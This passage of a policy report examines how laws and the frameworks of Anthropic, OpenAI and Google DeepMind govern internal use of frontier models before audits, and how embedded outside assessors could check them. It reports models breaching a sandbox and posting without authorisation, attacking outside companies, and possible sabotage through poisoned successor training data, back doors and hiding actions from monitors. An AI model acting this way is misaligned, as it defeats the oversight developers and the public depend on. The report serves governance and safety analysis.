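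The EU AI Act covers a system that its provider puts "into service" for its "own use", and Kwon and Casper read this as suggesting that internal use counts. The main exception is for systems developed and deployed solely for scientific research and development. A model that helps to write its successor's training code is doing research, but its developer usually means to sell it too, so the exception fits badly. It fits better if the company never intends to sell the model. A developer might therefore strengthen its claim to the exception by keeping a model internal, which is a perverse incentive if the worry is risk from internal use. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes a memo that argues for including internal deployment under the Act but also discusses exceptions and objections, so it remains unsettled whether the Act covers internal deployment.

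California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use explicitly. Some of their duties depend on whether a developer uses a model "extensively", which neither law defines, according to Kwon and Casper. Staff access to Mythos Preview from 24 February would probably count as extensive use, but the 24-hour test before it probably wouldn't. It is harder to classify a small group running thousands of agent sessions a day, or a developer using a new model to help audit itself, as when Claude sorted flagged transcripts. The developer could call that testing, although the model is doing a job that staff would otherwise do.

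A rule that applies only once extensive internal use begins, however strict, would also have failed to cover the Hugging Face breach and the attacks by Anthropic's models on outside companies, because these happened during testing.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires one approval and a good deal of reporting. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, approves relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. The policy does not list tests that Anthropic must finish before staff start using a model.

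Anthropic reports mainly through Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each one describes the company's models as of a date at most 30 days before publication. It includes every released model, but it includes a model in internal use only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from automated research or from misalignment in high-stakes settings, and that these risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

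Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model once it determines that the model is significantly riskier than any it has already analysed in public. The clock starts with the determination. If staff get the model on day *i* and Anthropic takes *w* days to reach its conclusion, the public may have to wait until day

*i* + *w* + 30,

and the policy sets no limit on *w*. The next Risk Report must then discuss how Anthropic decided to let staff use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This gives the company a reason to decide carefully, but nobody reviews the decision under this provision until after it has taken effect.

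Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" for a model that crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, though it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage.

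Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Developers could support this argument with monitoring, limits on access, and evidence that the model lacks the ability or the inclination. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but says it can't make a commitment to the industry recommendations that holds whatever other developers do. It makes a firmer commitment for the case where it alone has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research. It would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed.

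Anthropic says its own alignment assessments of models that can automate AI research will "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability. The policy doesn't set a minimum result or require the work to be done before staff get access, so Anthropic could satisfy the commitment with research it finishes months later.

Some critics think the February change gave up too much. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin objects that the policy no longer commits Anthropic to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. He also says that Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which supplements the policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei responded by listing Anthropic's costly choices, including its delay of Mythos and its support for SB 53. Those choices are evidence of the company's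 intentions, but Calvin's point is that the framework leaves Anthropic free to choose differently next time.

### The policy applied to Mythos Preview

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day staff got access to Mythos Preview. It required Risk Reports to cover an internal model once Anthropic had determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The company's first Risk Report, apparently published the same day, did not cover Mythos Preview.

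Whether it should have depends on what Anthropic had concluded by then. The company knew the model was a large advance, which was why it had held the 24-hour test. But the serious incidents in internal use had not happened yet, and the test had found no coherent misaligned goals. The coincidence of dates isn't good evidence of evasion, though it looks odd, because a company trying to avoid the rule could have removed all doubt by waiting a day. It does show how much the rule relies on a private judgement that outsiders can't date.

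The August Risk Report lists coverage dates among later changes to Anthropic's policy. If a report describes the company's models as of two or four weeks before publication, it plainly doesn't cover a model that staff first use on publication day. The change makes such cases clearer, but it also makes disclosure less likely.

Anthropic published its risk report on Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day it announced the limited release and 42 days after staff got access on 24 February. The policy's wording has changed since February, but the 30-day limit in the July version is still a useful benchmark. Anthropic would have met that limit if it determined on 8 March or later that the model was significantly riskier. If it determined this on 24 February, the report would have been 12 days late.

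By April Anthropic was using Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. The company considered six ways a model could raise the risk of later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or leaving back doors in code. Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved, so Anthropic couldn't rely on restricted access to rule out any of the six. It rated the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

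Part of the evidence for that rating came from pilot use by Anthropic's staff, so the company couldn't have completed the same report before any internal use, although it could have written a more tentative one. Interpretability had a small part in one of the main arguments, that Anthropic's earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous hidden goals. There the company says it is "further reassured" by its limited white-box work on recent models.

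The old policy probably would not have kept Mythos Preview from staff. Its AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and only one of the 18 people in Anthropic's survey thought the model could already replace one. Under the old policy, Anthropic would still have had to rule out that ability, which it had struggled to do for Opus 4.6. The current threshold is far higher, and a model well below it can still do serious damage from inside the company.

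The policy worked better for Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report covers the period up to 15 July and was published on 14 August. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, and it was noticeably better at many internal tasks. The same report raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The public learned of the model between 14 and 44 days after its training ended, which is quick for a system that outsiders would otherwise not have known about. The policy did not require Anthropic to publish before staff started using the model.

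### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to making safeguards a condition of internal use, because a model with Critical capability needs adequate safeguards during development, before staff could use it for anything. According to OpenAI's April 2025 summary of the framework, the High and Critical levels apply to three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards in a separate group of research categories, for which it was still developing evaluations. A hidden goal would therefore not have triggered the safeguards unless the model also had one of the tracked abilities.

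At the High level, the same summary requires safeguards before a system is "deployed" but doesn't define the word. Two reports support the decision, one assessing whether the model has crossed a threshold and the other describing the safeguards and how well they work. Both could include interpretability findings, but the summary doesn't require any.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the one required by the EU's Code of Practice. The Code spells out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI's document covers models that it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight, but it doesn't specify the cases. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework may include practices that go beyond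 legal requirements, so the document regulators can hold it to may be the less demanding of the two.

Under this framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. It must document its reasoning and any foreseeable circumstances in which that reasoning might no longer hold. In deciding, it considers test results, red-teaming by human experts, outside evaluations and advice from its Safety Advisory Group. The framework does not list interpretability as evidence, but its wording would allow it.

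The framework's tiers for loss of control show why this omission matters. Loss of control means that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At Tier 2, a model works about as well as a human expert on long tasks and can reliably escape detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. At Tier 3, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. If it ever placed a model in Tier 2, the behavioural evidence for approving internal use would be at its weakest, and the framework doesn't name other evidence to replace it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced stage reviews that add a decision before internal deployment, but these too leave reviewers to judge what is sufficient.

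### Google DeepMind's review of large internal deployments

Google DeepMind has the most explicit rule about internal use, although it applies only to some models. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. A September 2025 revision extended safety case reviews from external launches to large-scale internal rollouts at certain levels (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Before such a rollout, reviewers must be satisfied that the company has identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues passages from AI policy documents, quotes the company's reason, which is that at advanced levels of machine learning research ability, "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk".

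Such a review is an internal-use gate in this report's sense, but it applies only to large deployments of models that can do advanced AI research. A small team could use such a model for research without triggering a review, depending on what Google counts as large. The rule, as reported, also doesn't require anyone to examine the model's internals.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April, which adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, according to a post by Google DeepMind (2025) that has since been updated. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the new version also merges the company's treatment of misalignment with that of machine learning research. Frontier Risk considers the update an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin, and objects that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement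 with little outside accountability.

### What the laws require

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and send the authorities regular summaries of the risks from internal use. SB 53 also requires the framework to explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to use a model extensively inside the company. A large developer that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty. The penalty gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that wrote "we will complete an interpretability audit before internal use" would risk a fine whenever the audit was late, and it could avoid that risk by writing "we may conduct additional evaluations" instead.

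EU rules require the most documentation when a provider places a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the market. At that point, the provider must give the AI Office a detailed Model Report. For a model used only internally, Kwon and Casper found that the main document is the provider's general safety framework. Providers must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that senators introduced in September 2025, would direct regulators to test for scheming and loss of control. It would be enforced only when a developer releases a system externally, so a company could use a model internally without penalty, regardless of what the tests might have found.

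| Rule | Trigger for internal use | Duty and timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | putting a system into service for the provider's own use, or integrating a general-purpose model into one | maintain a safety framework; reassess after a material change; report serious incidents | for providers of general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
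| California's SB 53 | internal use, with some duties tied to "extensive" use | quarterly risk summary; yearly review of the framework; incident report within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | as in California, but limited to New York | as in California, but incident report within 72 hours; developers must register | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
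| Federal Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | none that regulators can enforce | yearly updates to Congress | applies only to external release |

The American penalties are small for the companies they target. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A penalty that size would give a company little financial reason to delay a leading model by a month. The European maximum is large enough to matter, but it applies to failures to assess and manage risk, and a provider may be able to show that it did both without keeping the model from staff.

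### Three gaps after the changes of 2026

Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the rules as of January 2026, concerning which models the rules cover, how they deal with models that keep changing, and what regulators can find out. New York has since settled the final text of its law, and the EU has amended the AI Act, but neither change seems to have closed any of the gaps.

California and New York laws already covered internal use, but the meaning of "extensively" was unclear. Companies have begun to supply their own definitions. Anthropic counts any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which is narrower than ordinary extensive use. Google considers the scale of the deployment together with a capability level, and OpenAI refers only to "some cases", without specifying them. The same model, used in the same way, could therefore be covered by one company's rule but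 not another's. The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed duties for high-risk systems and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review. These changes don't affect when a developer's staff may start using a frontier model.

OpenAI's compliance framework now partly addresses the problem of changing models. For models subject to the EU Act, it lists further training and new connections to the company's systems as possible reasons to update a model's report. It also requires a check every six months for the company's most capable models. But OpenAI decides whether a change is material, and it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though staff might keep using the old one.

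Quarterly summaries can miss a short internal period altogether. If California's reporting dates are 91 days apart and a model's internal period of 42 days starts at a random point between them, the chance that no reporting date falls within it is

(91 − 42) / 91 ≈ 54%.

A regulator would then probably read about a model like Mythos Preview only after its limited release. Even a summary that arrives before the release describes the risk from internal use that is already under way.

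Regulators still have little information about internal use. California and New York receive confidential summaries of risk without the underlying test data, and neither can independently verify them. New York's registration will identify developers but not the models they use. The federal bill would let regulators demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

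Incident reports may help more, because they have a short deadline and describe something that happened. OpenAI's long-running model had posted its results on GitHub by 11 May 2026, and the public learned of it on 20 July. If the incident had met California's legal definition and OpenAI had discovered it on 11 May, the company would have had to report it to the state by 26 May. It is unclear whether the incident met the definition, since the breached sandbox and unauthorised post caused little measurable damage. OpenAI defines severe harm in its framework as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, which is far above anything that has happened so far.

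### Whether any rule makes a finished audit a condition

None of these laws requires a developer to finish an audit of any kind before using a model internally. They require the developer to have a process, describe it, and report on it. Company policies go somewhat further. OpenAI needs safeguards in place before it develops a model with Critical capability, and Google DeepMind needs an approved safety case before a large internal rollout at certain research levels. Each company sets its own standard of proof and decides whether it has met that standard. Neither company's description of its rule specifies an interpretability audit.

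Anthropic's practice is stricter than its written policy, as its day of tests on Mythos Preview and its later review process show. Its 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for AI research starts when training ends, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Auditors could use that time to examine the model before it affects its successor, but the company could also do nothing for 14 days and still comply. Anthropic could make audits a requirement by naming the checks that must be complete when the wait ends.

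Amodei's proposed legislation would require more than disclosure. As Mathur describes it, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would also test models, and regulators could block training, internal deployment or commercial release if the risks were unacceptable. The outline doesn't specify what evidence regulators would accept, so it's unclear whether interpretability would be necessary.

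Critics considered an earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress less ambitious. According to thezvi, it was a variation on another federal proposal, the Frontier Act, and would have overridden much state law. Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a company's development or deployment, and thezvi didn't consider it clearly better than passing nothing. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them with its own rules on internal use, the two American statutes that require developers to report on that use could lose their force.

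## Whether outsiders can check an internal audit

Each developer currently decides for itself whether a model is ready for its staff to use. Outsiders who want to check that decision need the developer's help at almost every step.

### Why an unreleased model is hard to check

People outside a company can pay to test its public models but not those that only its staff use. They may not even know that an internal model exists, as with Anthropic's Model 2 before the August Risk Report.

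Developers can invite outside evaluators to examine such a model, but the developer decides what they see and what they may publish. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it API access to the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of its summary (METR, 2026). This access would not have been enough for an interpretability audit, since an ordinary API returns text and not activations.

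The version under test can also change before the evaluators finish. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes this happening when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own red-teaming had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. A model in internal use may keep changing for as long as staff use it, so evaluators may never have a final configuration to test.

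Developers have good reasons for some of the secrecy. Details of a model's weaknesses could help criminals, and details of its training could help competitors. AI companies also worry that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

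### The September commitments and Anthropic's scheme

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders much deeper access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company. He wanted them to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too.

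The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as they went on. The Reuters account appears in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

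Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. This right matters, since readers know about the redactions in METR's assessment of research acceleration only because METR disclosed them.

METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) describes Anthropic's two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing a chapter of the August Risk Report, is in this tier.

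Six people may not be enough. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Krell was commenting as an outsider, but the team that investigated the Hugging Face breach did have this problem. Its three researchers had six days on site at OpenAI and more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

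### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a different task. The table is based on the terms thezvi quotes from OpenAI and the assessors.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | four months, with six people | two reports, with redactions |
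| METR | What misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did the company miss? | checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | none reported | findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests after training good and broad enough? | selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some researchers | six weeks, then about eight in early 2027 | nothing about models that are only in internal use |
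| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | internal models and systems | none reported | mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo has the broadest task. Its researchers will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Nobody can assess the third claim until staff have started using a model. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims, so the second report will include both evidence that could be gathered before internal use and evidence that could not.

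OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from what it publishes, but not just because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. The rule about conversations is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that something was missing but not what it was.

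Within the run OpenAI selected, METR can decide what to look for and how to test the model. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. The two organisations have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

Goodfire's agreement is the closest to an interpretability audit. Its researchers will study models' internals during training, early enough to affect the model before staff receive it. But they will also help OpenAI debug the model and will report mainly to the people training it. thezvi compares this to contract work, and mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. The work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much reason to believe they are.

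Apollo has better terms than Goodfire for telling the public what it finds, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes access to code, data and training records and the ability to query checkpoints, and does not mention activations. An independent interpretability audit would need access like Goodfire's and better disclosure terms than Apollo's.

### The dispute over employee-like access

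Critics quickly compared these agreements with Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

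These limits matter more for checking an audit than for testing a model. Assessors can study a model's behaviour by sampling its transcripts. But evidence of whether an engineer's objection reached the people who approved internal use is more likely to be in a chat thread, or in the memory of someone who isn't on the approved list. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Checking that a company does so was the first job Amodei gave embedded evaluators.

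Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in full. Both men are in dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main point.

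OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the September White House accord. ITPro quotes the company as saying these commitments involve "independent assessments of our safety controls". thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but the accord asks for less than Altman promised.

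The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but it explains less well why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower than those Anthropic had given METR a month earlier. However, Anthropic's other partnerships are more limited, and Apollo has more freedom to publish at OpenAI than SecureBio has at Anthropic. OpenAI's terms have also improved. According to CNA, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August, they could publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

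### What a four-month assessment can cover

Even with unlimited access, Apollo's assessment would take too long to finish before each new model reaches staff. Apollo gave no start date, but if its team had begun the day after the announcement, it would have finished around 17 March 2027. Anthropic finished training Model 4 between 32 and 122 days after Model 2, with Model 3 in between, an average of 16 to 61 days per model. At that pace, at least two new models would finish training during a four-month assessment. OpenAI seems to develop models at a similar pace, since GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale 75 days after GPT-6 Astra began rolling out, and the company had shelved another version in between.

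A six-week assessment like Transluce's would also take too long. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its limited release, so an assessment that started on the first day of internal use would have ended the day partners got the model.

Outsiders can still do a lot of the work before a model exists, by assessing things that carry over from one model to the next. Let *d* be the total time an assessment takes, and split it into

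*d* = *d*ₚ + *d*ₘ,

where *d*ₚ is the time spent on the developer's process (its tests, containment, monitoring and training methods) and *d*ₘ is the time spent on one particular model. Only *d*ₘ has to fit into the assurance window. Suppose that the process takes 100 days to assess and each model takes another five. If the findings on the process remain valid for four models, the assessors need 100 + 4 × 5 = 120 days instead of 4 × 105 = 420, and each model has to wait for five days at most.

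METR already does some work of this kind. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than individual models, and intends to repeat the exercise periodically whether or not a company is about to release a model. The two researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. One could have let agents, including any running on later models, hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

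Assessing a training run can also help with the next model. If METR finds that some tasks in OpenAI's largest run rewarded cheating, the company can remove them before reusing the rest. Findings about a model itself carry over less well to its successor. An outsider who had studied Claude Opus 4.6 thoroughly would have had little warning of the incidents that the more capable Mythos Preview caused.

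Findings about a process also go out of date, and publishing them takes time. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, when the company was already expanding it. Their summary appeared on 22 October, 72 days after they finished, and they had not verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes the company's models as of 15 July, and METR's reviews of it came out 97 and 113 days after that date. METR did most of that work before it had employee-like access, so later reviews may be faster.

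### What an outsider would need to sign off before first use

To approve a model before staff use it, outsiders would already have to be inside the company when training ends. If they had to agree a scope, choose a team and get security clearance for each model, the assurance window would be over before they started. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to this because it is ongoing and METR's team has the same tools as the company's own risk assessors.

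Outsiders would also need to know that the snapshot they examined is the one staff receive. A developer could give them a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that changes if even one number in the file does, and let them compare it with the hash of the version running on the company's servers. The hash would not cover the system prompt, tools or safeguards, which the outsiders would have to check separately. AISI's difficulty with GPT-5.5 concerned that kind of setting.

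Outsiders need training data to interpret good results. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, has argued that only this data can show whether developers trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown. An interpretability audit would also need the model's activations. Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture could be an obstacle, since recording activations layer by layer reveals how many layers a model has and how large they are. Anthropic's staff could run the tools for METR, but METR would then depend on the company for the evidence it was checking.

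Outside assessors would also need the power to withhold approval, and neither company has described giving them that power. An assessor who disagrees with the company's decision can say so publicly later, but by then staff may have been using the model for months.

It looks feasible now for an embedded outside assessor to confirm that a developer ran the checks it had promised, on the version staff will use, and that someone with authority had read the unresolved findings. For Mythos Preview, two or three people could have done this during the 24-hour test by watching the dozen checks and reading the recommendation to research leadership. They could also have published the date internal use began, which outsiders seldom learn. Asking them to certify that the model was safe would have been too much, because the available tools often miss hidden goals. They probably wouldn't have predicted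 the incidents that followed either, since the company's own staff didn't.

Even this narrow sign-off depends on assessors who are free to refuse it. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and dispute resolution, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason not to delay a model that the whole company is waiting to use.
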